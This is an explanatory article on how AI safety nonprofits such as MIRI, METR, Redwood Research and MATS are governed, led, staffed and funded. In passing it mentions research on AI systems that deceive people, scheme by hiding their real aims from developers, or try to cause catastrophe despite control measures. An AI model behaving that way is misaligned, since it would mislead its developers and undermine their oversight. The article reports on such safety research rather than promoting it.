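# Executive directors, boards and leadership succession in AI safety nonprofits

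## What is an AI safety nonprofit, and who controls it?

An AI safety nonprofit is an organisation, usually a charity, that works to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It has no owners, and a board, typically a handful of people with jobs elsewhere, holds final legal power over it. A chief executive, whose title may be executive director, CEO or managing director, runs it and reports to the board. Most of these organisations are small and many are less than ten years old, so who leads them and how that person eventually leaves can affect them a great deal. Outsiders learn about their internal affairs mostly from the organisations' own announcements, annual reports and the accounts they have to publish.

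### What these organisations do

Some AI safety nonprofits do technical research. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, studies how AI systems break under attack and how they might deceive people, among other problems. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced the funding commitments it had won during 2025 and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

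METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In November 2026 it listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its Form 990 (the annual public filing of US nonprofits). Its funding has grown a great deal since then, with about $71 million in new commitments over roughly six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page.

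GovAI does policy research and trains people for careers in AI policy. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from around 30 at the start of the year, and spent $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure. MATS mainly does training, pairing newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Its website lists more than 40 staff, and the cash gifts listed for 2025 in its *Financial Transparency* add up to about $20.9 million.

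The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has moved from research towards campaigning. Between 2024 and 2025, its research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million and its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million, according to its *Financial Statements*. Its total spending in 2025 was $7.7 million. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, and MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people that spring. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that the fundraiser and two gifts early in 2026, of $10 million and $2.9 million, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

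These sums are not directly comparable, because a commitment may cover several years while the spending figures cover one. MIRI, METR and GovAI each spent between $7 million and $12 million a year in their latest published accounts. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which does research and promotes safety standards, had a 2024 budget of $7.2 million, according to Impala Digital's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Smaller groups are common. Apart Research sought $954,800 for 2025 to pay for eight staff and its programmes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget*. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the Institute for Law & AI had 28 staff at the end of 2025, eight more than a year earlier, and expected to increase its staff by another 50% in 2026.

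### No owners, and a board with the last word

Unlike a company, a nonprofit has no shareholders who own it and can sell it, share its profits and vote out its directors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society and Californian nonprofit, is "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to its bylaws. A nonprofit may still take in more than it spends. METR had a surplus of $5.4 million in 2024, and MIRI held net assets of $12.4 million at the end of 2025. No founder, board member or donor has a share in that money. If the organisation closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charitable purpose.

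Legal control therefore rests with the board. Holden Karnofsky describes the usual arrangement in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He has sat on many boards and co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. A board usually has three to ten members, most of whom do not work for the nonprofit. A majority of them can dismiss the chief executive, dissolve the organisation, and add or remove board members. Karnofsky likens the board to an owner. The comparison fits the board's powers, but its members cannot sell the organisation or pay themselves its surplus. He adds that boards seldom use their powers.

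An organisation's bylaws, its internal rulebook, set out the board's powers. For example, the bylaws of the Tor Project (2023), a privacy software nonprofit outside AI safety, give the "general management" of its affairs to a board of at least three directors. A board that meets every few months can't manage daily work, so it delegates this to a chief executive, whom it appoints. The chief executive hires and dismisses staff, spends within a board-approved budget, and signs contracts. Staff and donors have no vote on who leads the organisation unless the bylaws or another agreement gives them one, although a large donor can stop giving.

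A nonprofit's bylaws determine who can dismiss its board. Karnofsky writes that only the board itself can, by majority vote, which is true when the board elects its own members, a common arrangement. At the Open Source Endowment Foundation, also outside AI safety, the organisation's members elect some of the directors and the board elects the rest. The board can remove the directors it elected, with or without cause. Either the members or two thirds of the board can remove the directors the members elected. A director who misses three meetings in a row automatically loses the seat. A parent organisation can also have the power to appoint directors. MATS runs its British operation through a separate London company whose only member is the American charity, so the charity's board ultimately controls the company.

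When a board elects its own members, a few votes can control the organization. On a board of five, three members can dismiss the chief executive and then, under typical bylaws, remove a colleague who objected. The nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. A chief executive who has a seat on a five-member board and two reliable allies can also block a dismissal.

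In a small organisation, the chief executive can answer to people who work there. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is not on its five-member board, but its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, are. Bourgon runs the organisation that employs them, but with one more vote they could dismiss him. The board also controls the budget. When MIRI reorganised in 2023, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical research was most promising, and the board gave each of them a separate sum to fund the work he preferred.

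### Duties, and two legal systems

Board members hold this power on behalf of the organisation's purpose, and American law expresses the limits as three duties:

- Care: to pay attention, and to decide as carefully as a sensible person would in the same position.
- Loyalty: to put the organisation's interests before one's own, which in a conflict of interest means disclosure and usually recusal, that is, withdrawal from the discussion or vote.
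- Obedience: to keep the organisation within the law and true to its stated purposes.

The last of these gives a board more freedom than it seems to. MIRI's stated objective in its accounts is, in short, that society should be better off when somebody builds a machine more intelligent than people. A purpose this broad lets a board move most of an organisation's money from mathematics to public outreach. A charity whose founding documents named only mathematical research would have to change them first.

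Board members of charities in England and Wales are called trustees, and they owe much the same duties under different names. The larger differences are in who enforces those duties and whether a board member may also be an employee.

An American nonprofit gets its legal existence from a state and its tax status from the federal government. MIRI, for example, is a Georgia corporation that operates in California. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations from income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. The Internal Revenue Service can withdraw that status, but the state attorney general polices the board's conduct and normally has to ask a court to remove a director. Most 501(c)(3) organisations must file some version of Form 990 every year. Those with at least $200,000 of income or $500,000 of assets must file the full form,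 which shows the pay of officers and key employees.

In England and Wales a single regulator, the Charity Commission, registers and supervises charities. After opening a formal inquiry, it can suspend or remove a trustee itself. Charities can take more than one legal form. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, is a company limited by guarantee, meaning that instead of shareholders it has members who promise a small sum towards its debts. It is subject to company law as well as charity law. The Center on Long-term Risk (*Trustees' Report*, 2024) is a Charitable Incorporated Organisation, a form made for charities, which needs to register only with the Commission. In either form the legal members are often the trustees themselves, so many English boards also choose their own successors.

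Board members of American nonprofits may be paid employees, as at MIRI, but English trustees normally serve unpaid, and a charity can employ one only with explicit authority from its governing document, the Charity Commission or a court. The chief executive of an English charity therefore usually attends board meetings without a vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), for example, lists the managing director among the "key management personnel" and not among the trustees.

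Neither US nor English law allows a charity to back a candidate for office. A 501(c)(3) may lobby for legislation as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work, and an English charity may campaign for a change in the law if doing so serves its charitable purpose.

### Three legal homes

An independent nonprofit is a legal entity whose own board can dismiss its head. A group can have a name, a website and an executive director without being a legal entity, and many AI safety groups began as projects inside another organisation.

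A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that houses a project with no legal identity of its own. The sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff and signs the contracts, usually for a percentage of the project's income. Apart Research set aside 11% of its 2025 target, or $107,600, for indirect costs and fiscal sponsorship together. The sponsor's management, and above it the sponsor's board, can dismiss the head of the project. The project may have its own advisory board, but that board can't dismiss anyone unless the sponsor has agreed to give it that power. MATS was a sponsored project of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative until 2024, when it became a charity with its own bylaws. METR started in a similar way, as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and left in December 2023. In both cases, a new board gained the final say over the leadership. Effective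 Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed a group of projects in the same way.

A university centre has no separate legal existence either, and its head is a university employee. The IC² Institute's *Staff Organizational Chart* (2026) shows an example from outside AI safety. The institute belongs to the University of Texas, and its executive director is directly below the university's vice president for research. A centre's director can be dismissed through this line of management. A professor who loses the directorship may well remain a professor, because tenure protects only the academic post. The university can also close the centre, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

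Founders are much more secure in some of these arrangements than in others. The founder of an independent nonprofit often recruits the first board, and so helps choose the people who will judge the founder's performance. A project leader under a sponsor or in a university answers to people who were already in place and have other interests to protect. This offers protection against a bad leader, but those people may know little about AI safety and may end the work for unrelated reasons.

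### Executive director, CEO, president

Job titles are a poor guide to who controls a nonprofit. "Executive director" is the traditional title for the chief executive of an American nonprofit. It sounds like a seat on the board, because board members are also called directors, but the executive director often has no seat. To avoid this confusion, MIRI allows only board members to have "director" in their titles. Soares was on the board, so he was executive director while he ran the institute. Bourgon took over in 2023 without a board seat, so he became CEO.

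Few organisations are so strict. METR has a director of operations, GovAI has a director of talent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has a managing director and a research director, neither of whom is a trustee.

"President" is an even vaguer title, which can mean the chief executive, the chair of the board or a senior colleague of the chief executive. Soares took the title when he gave up the top job, and kept a central role in strategy. The team page in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* lists one co-founder, Adam Gleave, as CEO and the other, Karl Berzins, as president. Ryan Kidd is now both CEO and president of MATS. An earlier filing, in data republished by Siviq, lists Kidd and Christian Smith as co-executive directors and Joshua Jacobson as president.

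The same person's title can differ between documents. METR announced in April 2024 that Emma Abele was moving from president to executive director, but its Form 990 for that year lists her as "CEO/COO".

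## What does the chief executive do?

Whatever the title, the chief executive decides what the organisation works on, who does the work and how to spend the money, within limits that the board sets. In a small organisation, the chief executive also does much of the work. In *Writing about my job*, Balderson (2025) describes running Hive, an online community for farmed animal advocates, which then had the equivalent of about five full-time staff. Strategy made up "maybe 20%" of her job. Most of the rest was management, operations, fundraising, communications and checking whether Hive's programmes worked.

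A chief executive's week might include meeting individual staff, writing a grant application, giving a talk, calling donors and assessing a job applicant's trial work. Balderson also dealt with whatever her colleagues were too busy to fix. She wrote about the job partly because some heads of animal advocacy groups had resigned after finding it very different from what they had imagined.

Hive works in another field, and one person's account can't establish what is typical. But many AI safety groups are about as small, and their heads make the same kinds of decisions.

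### Choosing what to work on

The main strategic decision in a research nonprofit is which problem to work on, and it may take a year or more to find out that the choice was a bad one. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, is a well-documented case. When it introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, it had ten staff, including Nate Thomas as CEO, Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Around that time, Redwood began to put much of its effort into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute.

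Shlegeris, who later became chief executive, discussed that decision with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. They said interpretability had looked promising and seemed to suit Shlegeris, who thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now regrets choosing on that basis, as other skills turned out to matter more. He thinks Redwood's real strength was working out how AI development was likely to go and which fairly easy safety measures nobody else would get round to.

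Redwood's own research produced the evidence against its bet on interpretability. The team developed causal scrubbing, a method that scores how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, and tried it on explanations that researchers had put forward over the years, which scored poorly. In December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether interpretability deserved so much of the organisation's effort. He became steadily more doubtful, and now says that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically".

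The eventual replacement grew out of a meeting in which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked what Redwood would do if it had to align AI systems immediately. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, and then two months. The result was a research programme on AI control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to. An average of two or three people worked on the first control paper for about four months.

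Greenblatt partly disagrees about what went wrong. He blames many of the mistakes on poor research judgement, such as not knowing when to give up on an approach, and worries that Redwood has since become too cautious about ambitious projects. Both men are judging their own work in hindsight. Still, Redwood had no sales figures to show that its direction wasn't working, so the people who had chosen it had to notice for themselves. Shlegeris helped to choose that direction before he became chief executive. In a research organisation, the person with the strongest views about the research can set the strategy without being chief executive.

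Strategy also includes closing things that people use. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes, and decided to close it about a year and a half later. Two members of Lightcone's team explained their reasons to the office's users in its internal chat and later republished the messages in a post also titled *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. They included a graph of how many people used a keycard each week.

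A chief executive may take an organisation out of the nonprofit sector. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from its developers, decided in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would build a separate product arm, starting with tools to monitor AI coding agents, while continuing to expand its research. Philanthropy would still fund part of the governance work and some of the research. The head of such an organisation must satisfy customers as well as donors, and decide how much time researchers may spend on products.

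### Hiring, managing and spending

At a young organisation the chief executive takes part in nearly every hire. Senior managers are the hardest people to find, according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well* by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on AI safety and other global problems. In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, AI safety organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. They want people who have managed a growing organisation and also understand the arguments about AI risk well enough to make strategic decisions, but few applicants meet both requirements.

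FAR.AI was looking for a chief operating officer to help it grow when its chief executive, Adam Gleave, appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* in September 2025. It has since appointed Boston Nyer. A chief executive gives up more in this appointment than in most, because the chief operating officer will take over decisions that the chief executive used to make.

The chief executive's judgement of people matters more when an organisation is growing fast. 80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If it succeeds, at least half of its staff will then have worked there for less than a year. The chief executive will have to judge many of them, and the managers who supervise them, on very little evidence.

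Chief executives can hire and dismiss staff, but they publish much less about dismissals. Balderson says she found it hard to learn skills such as giving timely feedback and holding people to account without losing their trust. She has no manager to consult each week, but she can discuss many personnel decisions with her managing director, whom she coaches and who supervises most of Hive's team.

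Managing senior staff largely means deciding what to leave to them. At Redwood, Greenblatt spent two months on a question raised at the end of a meeting, and that work led to the organisation's main research programme. The same freedom had produced less a year earlier, when he spent a long time on interpretability work, most of which Redwood never published. A manager can't easily tell at the time which kind of project is under way, and a chief executive who isn't a researcher may have to rely on someone else's opinion.

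The chief executive proposes a budget to the board and then has to keep to it. An organisation may also limit which donations it accepts. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction, because it assesses those companies' models. It does accept free use of the models for its evaluations and research. The rule protects METR's independence but excludes some of the richest potential donors in the field, so its chief executive has to raise money elsewhere.

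### Answering to the board

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) runs courses and helps local AI safety groups get started. It advertised for a part-time executive director who would shape its strategy, develop new programmes and raise money for them. The director would join a monthly call with the board to report on progress and discuss partnerships, fundraising and any decisions that need the board's input. The board would have to approve major new programmes and significant expenses, but the director would decide much else, including whether ENAIS should do more to help found city and national groups.

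The advertisement doesn't define "major" or "significant". Many boards set a figure above which a commitment needs their approval. Without one, the chief executive has to guess when to ask. If they ask too often, the board ends up managing the organisation, and if they ask too seldom, the board hears about commitments too late to object.

Gergő Gáspár, the previous executive director of ENAIS, left to run another organisation but joined the ENAIS board and was to help choose and train his successor. He can explain why ENAIS does things as it does, which is valuable in an organisation with so few staff. But a successor who wants to drop one of his programmes may have to make the case to a board that includes him.

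Balderson tries to involve her board in strategic decisions and to keep operational ones for herself and her staff. The board learns how Hive is doing from updates she writes. This is normal, and it gives a chief executive a good deal of influence over how the board judges their work. A monthly call gives board members more chances to ask questions than a quarterly meeting does, but they still depend largely on the chief executive for answers.

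### Speaking for the organisation

The head of an AI safety organisation represents it to funders, journalists, governments and AI companies. On 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, testified before the US Senate. According to Apollo's blog, he warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting less reliable and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception.

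METR's written testimony to the Senate on the same day, about incidents involving AI agents, came from its president, Chris Painter, not its chief executive. According to his METR profile, *Chris Painter*, he is responsible for METR's dealings with governments and AI companies. This frees the chief executive from work that can take a great deal of time. The drawback is that officials and companies build their relationship with the president, who may speak in public about research that other people direct. The president and chief executive have to agree in advance on METR's views.

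The work involves a lot of travel. Balderson writes that executive directors typically make at least one or two week-long trips a quarter, for conferences, meetings with funders and community events, and that this is hard on people with responsibilities at home.

Many leaders in a small field also have roles in one another's organisations. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, is on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre he co-founded. He also advises five other groups and recommends grants through the funding platform Manifund, according to MATS. Such roles bring early news of people and projects, which is useful to an organisation that trains researchers. They also take time and can create conflicts of interest when one of those groups competes with MATS for money or staff.

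### From five staff to fifty

As an organisation grows, its chief executive spends less time doing the work and more time managing the people who do it. At first, a founder carries out ideas personally and solves problems that have no set procedure. Later, as *Founder vs. CEO* describes, specialists take over the direct work, and the founder spends most of the day managing people and getting them to agree. Balderson noticed the same change at Hive, even with only about five staff. She had built programmes from scratch as a co-founder, but as executive director she had to coordinate other people, and she hired an executive coach to help her adjust.

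She expects the head of a 50-person charity would have similar high-level duties but could delegate much more of the daily work. She hasn't run one, and says she would like to read an account by someone who has. The staff lists of AI safety organisations support her guess, although they show people's posts, not how they spend their time.

Redwood already had three executives when it had ten people, but their jobs overlapped. Zito was both chief operating officer and a software engineer. METR, which now has more than 30 staff, has given more of the chief executive's work to specialists. Its *Head of People* job advertisement assigns that role the design of recruitment, the induction of new staff and performance management. Its *Head of Operations* advertisement describes a leadership team in which the CEO, the chief operating officer and the head of research agree on priorities and plan hiring.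 The chief executive's main task in such a team is often to make the decisions that the other members can't settle.

MATS, with more than 40 staff, has a further layer of management. A chief operating officer and a chief of staff work under Kidd, and separate people lead the research, programme and operations teams. Most staff are therefore at least two levels below the chief executive, who hears about their problems late or in a tidied-up version.

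General jobs at FAR.AI have turned into specialised ones. An older version of *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists Gleave's co-founder Karl Berzins as chief operating officer, Taylor Boyle as business operations manager and Karolina Walęcik as a business analyst. The newer version lists Berzins as president, Boyle as head of finance and Walęcik as chief of staff in a separate executive office. FAR.AI has also added heads of programmes and engineering, and Edward Yee, once head of strategic projects, is now chief growth officer. Gleave has been chief executive throughout, but his job has probably changed at least as much as theirs.

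A chief operating officer and a chief of staff relieve the chief executive in different ways. A chief operating officer turns decisions into systems, such as a hiring procedure or a salary scale. In a small team, this person may also run events or lead a hiring round, although somebody else nearly always handles payroll and taxes. A chief of staff works specifically for the chief executive. Some sit in on most of the chief executive's meetings and manage the inbox, while others take over whole projects. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that running an important hiring round and drafting public statements had freed the CEO for more urgent strategic questions.

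Both posts cost money that could pay for a researcher, so they are worth funding only if the chief executive hands over the work. Balderson says she still has to resist trying to solve everything herself.

### Hours and pay

ENAIS offered its top job as a part-time post. Balderson's job is officially full-time, but she works much longer hours because there is always more to do. She keeps one or two days a week free of meetings so she can think.

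Salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, according to 80,000 Hours, although experienced managers may be able to earn more elsewhere. Form 990 is the best public source for a particular US chief executive's pay. It reports pay by calendar year, so somebody who took over in September will seem to earn a third of their real salary, and it lists pay from related organisations in a separate column. A project inside a fiscal sponsor doesn't file its own form, and its head's salary may not appear at all. Larger English charities usually publish the number of staff in each pay band above £60,000 and a combined total for senior managers, which may not reveal what the chief executive earns.

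### Sharing the top job

Few people are good at research, management, fundraising and public speaking, and fewer enjoy all four. Some organisations therefore split the job between two equal chief executives, or between a founder who leads the research and a colleague who runs the organisation.

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford co-founded Rethink Priorities, which does research on animal welfare, global health, AI policy and other subjects. They became co-CEOs in 2018, when they were its only two researchers, and led it together until it had more than 60 staff. Davis then became sole CEO. Wildeford stayed to work on AI projects and also held an advisory post at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsors.

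Rethink Priorities explained the change only in general terms, saying it followed discussions about future growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. The simplest reading is that one co-chief executive wanted to concentrate on a single subject while the organisation still needed somebody to run all of it. Such an announcement would be unlikely to mention a quarrel, so not mentioning one is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Either way, the arrangement had lasted for years and through a great deal of growth, which suggests that shared leadership can work.

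Five Talents, a British charity outside AI safety, also has co-chief executives. Its *What it means to be a Co-CEO* explains that each leads different functions from day to day. They share responsibility for strategy, fundraising, legal compliance and the welfare of the team, and they answer to the board together. Staff know whom to ask about most things because the functions are divided, but the division doesn't help when the two disagree about a shared responsibility such as strategy. Then only the board can decide, and a board of volunteers may have to settle questions that a single chief executive would have settled quickly.

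Shawn Cole, who runs an executive search firm, described to Fortune (2025) how partnerships between two leaders fail in companies. Staff form factions, the leaders give inconsistent messages, and decisions slow down. Some failures start with a misunderstanding, when one leader believes the arrangement is temporary or that they will eventually get the whole job. Companies call Cole in after things have gone wrong, so he sees more failures than successes. But a board could prevent that kind of misunderstanding fairly easily by writing down how long the arrangement is meant to last and what happens when it ends.

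MATS also moved from two equal leaders to one. Kidd's former co-executive director, Christian Smith, is now chief operating officer under him. The two co-founders still divide the work, but it is now much clearer who makes the final decisions.

In April 2024, Emma Abele became METR's executive director and its founder, Beth Barnes, became head of research. Abele had joined in March 2023 as chief of staff and gradually taken on more of the management, while she and Barnes decided strategy together, according to an earlier METR profile, *Emma Abele*. In an announcement excerpted in PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director*, METR said it wanted a structure to suit "the needs of the team and the strengths of key team members".

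This let Barnes concentrate on research and gave the staff a full-time manager. But it is awkward for a founder to work under somebody who arrived as chief of staff. If the two disagreed about which research to fund, Abele had the formal authority, but Barnes had the scientific reputation and probably closer ties to funders. Nothing METR has published suggests that this caused trouble, but the division was short-lived. Abele has been on leave since February 2025 and is now an adviser and board member, according to her newer profile, METR's *Emma Abele*. Barnes, who is CEO according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, now reports to a board that includes Abele. MIRI has had a similar division of roles between Bourgon and Soares since 2023.

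The Center for AI Safety created the post of president in June 2026, and its chief executive, Dan Hendrycks, remained executive director. The new president, Devin Kim, came from the AI company xAI. According to the centre's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim is in charge of the research mission, organisational strategy and the centre's growing contacts with policymakers, national security officials and the AI community. Hendrycks said the centre needed "operational and technical leadership" to match its growth.

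The appointment adds a senior technical manager but leaves the limits of several jobs unclear. Research and strategy are a large part of what a chief executive normally decides, and the announcement doesn't describe what Hendrycks keeps. The Center for AI Safety had already asked Josué Estrada to guide "organizational strategy", operations and relations with large donors when it hired him as chief operating officer. Hendrycks can presumably settle disagreements about strategy between the president and the chief operating officer, as long as he is available and both accept that the decision is his. The centre may well have a more exact division of duties on paper than its press releases describe.

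On the same day the centre launched the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, with its own executive director, Isaac Harris, and chief operating officer. The announcement calls the institute both a new organisation and part of the centre. Harris is a chief executive only if the institute has a separate board that can dismiss him. Otherwise he is a senior manager, despite his title, and Hendrycks or Kim can overrule him.

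## How does the chief executive raise money, and what power do funders have?

A chief executive can delegate research and operations but usually keeps the job of raising money. AI safety nonprofits sell very little. Most of their income comes from a few foundations and wealthy donors, who tend to want to talk to the person in charge before committing millions of dollars.

### The main funders in 2026

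Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 funding for all causes, including global health and animal welfare, was a little over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

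The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders. Manifund, which publishes it, says many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. Some money appears twice because one funder may give through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
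| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own AI programme. Macroscopic makes investments as well as grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation controls the company OpenAI and holds a 26% stake in it, worth about $130 billion in October 2026.

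On these figures, Coefficient supplied about three quarters of the seven funders' total in 2025 and will supply somewhat more than half in 2026. A chief executive can still ask only a few funders for a very large grant, but a refusal from Coefficient matters less than it did.

Smaller funders open and close. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years gave grants to individuals and new groups, is shutting down. Its managers will supervise the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Its replacement started with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

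### From first conversation to report

Some grants start with an open call. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the US and China could help make AI safe. Astralis and Macroscopic offered about $10 million in all, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants with a project in mind could expect to spend less than an hour on the first form, then get an initial response within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

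Other grants start with a conversation. Jason Gross asked Coefficient for $10,000 to cover an experiment's computing costs. Jake Mendel, the grantmaker he approached, encouraged him to be more ambitious, and their talks with Rajashree Agrawal led to a $1 million grant. Gross and Agrawal later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct. Mendel (2025) tells this story in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* to show that grantmakers help create proposals as well as judge them.

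Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, describes the grantmaker's work in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). The grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Along the way, they may ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, suggest a new post, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. On large grants, Mendel often leaves non-technical questions, such as whether the organisation has a healthy board, to a colleague, so a chief executive can expect questions about governance as well as research.

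The person who approves a grant may know much less about the subject than the grantmaker who investigated it. Hazell says a grant can look obvious to a specialist but not at all obvious to the head of the funder, so the grantmaker has to argue for it internally. A chief executive can help by writing a short case that the grantmaker can reuse, including what the nonprofit would do without the money.

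If the funder approves the grant, the two sides agree on its amount, purpose, period and payment dates. The chief executive then reports on progress, and the report in effect starts the next application. A small grant can lead to much larger ones. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, which began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

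But renewals can come too late. AI Safety Support, an earlier group that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its founder was also burnt out by then.

### Too few grantmakers

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made this estimate in 20 minutes in March 2026 and calls it low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs brings the total to perhaps 70 to 90. The table above lists 105 staff, which is reasonably close, since not everyone at a funder investigates grants.

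Coefficient's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on track for more than $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, according to Mendel. That is about $47 million per investigator.

For many chief executives, a grantmaker's time is harder to get than money. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough for Coefficient to fund either fail or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so staff could spend more time finding founders and designing new projects. A chief executive who applies early and answers questions quickly has an advantage that has little to do with research quality.

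Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, since Mendel was advertising jobs on his team and Hazell wanted more people to become grantmakers. But saying that Coefficient let good proposals go makes it look bad, which gives the claim some credibility. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works faster, using temporary recommenders who study organisations for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. Coefficient's staff doubt that people with more time and inside knowledge would always make the same choices as these recommenders.

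Coefficient's grantmakers give several reasons why an organisation they think well of can still be short of money. It may want to rely less on Coefficient but find other funders' money harder to get. The extra work it could do with more money may be useful but fall below the return Coefficient expects. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or its renewal may be waiting in the queue. Hazell adds that the donors behind a funder sometimes rule out grants that its staff would like to make.

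A chief executive who hears nothing for months can't tell whether the organisation has fallen below the funder's bar or is still in the queue. Asking the funder helps them decide whether they need a different plan or only enough cash to wait.

### Restricted funding

A donor can give money for general use or restrict it to a named purpose. Donors often have good reasons to restrict a gift. A foundation may admire one research team and have doubts about the rest of the organisation, or its own rules may forbid paying for lobbying.

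If donors have restricted $4 million of an organisation's $5 million budget to three research projects, a new chief executive can redirect at most $1 million, and rent, accounting and salaries outside the projects may already take most of that. If the new leader ends a project, the donor has to agree before the unspent money can be used for another purpose, and may want it back. Project money normally can't pay for an interim chief executive or a firm to search for a permanent one, unless the grant includes a general allowance for overheads.

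The larger the share of funds that is restricted, the more of the previous leader's strategy the new one has to carry out. Candidates can check this share before accepting the job, because charity accounts in the US and Britain normally show restricted and unrestricted funds separately. They should also ask when each grant ends. A restriction with four months left is a minor nuisance, but a new leader may not be willing to wait out one with three years left.

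### How long the money lasts

A hypothetical organisation spends $5 million a year and has $3.5 million in the bank. Its income normally equals its spending, and one funder provides 70% of that income, or $3.5 million a year. That funder's grant has ended, and the renewal is late.

The other donors still give $1.5 million a year, so the organisation now loses $3.5 million a year, or about $292,000 a month. Its runway is 12 months. But closing an organisation properly also costs money, for notice pay, severance, the rest of the lease and the final accounts. If an orderly closure needs $1.25 million, the organisation can spend only $2.25 million while it waits:

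($3.5 million − $1.25 million) ÷ $3.5 million a year × 12 months = 7.7 months

The chief executive therefore has about 7.7 months to decide whether to close. After that, each month of waiting uses money set aside for the closure, such as staff severance.

In the example, the deadline comes after only 4.3 months if $1 million of the bank balance is restricted to a project that hasn't started, because the organisation can't use that money to keep going. If the chief executive instead cuts annual costs by $1 million as soon as the renewal is late, the yearly loss falls to $2.5 million and the deadline moves to 10.8 months. The cut adds about three months, but the organisation may lose good people unnecessarily if the grant arrives the following week.

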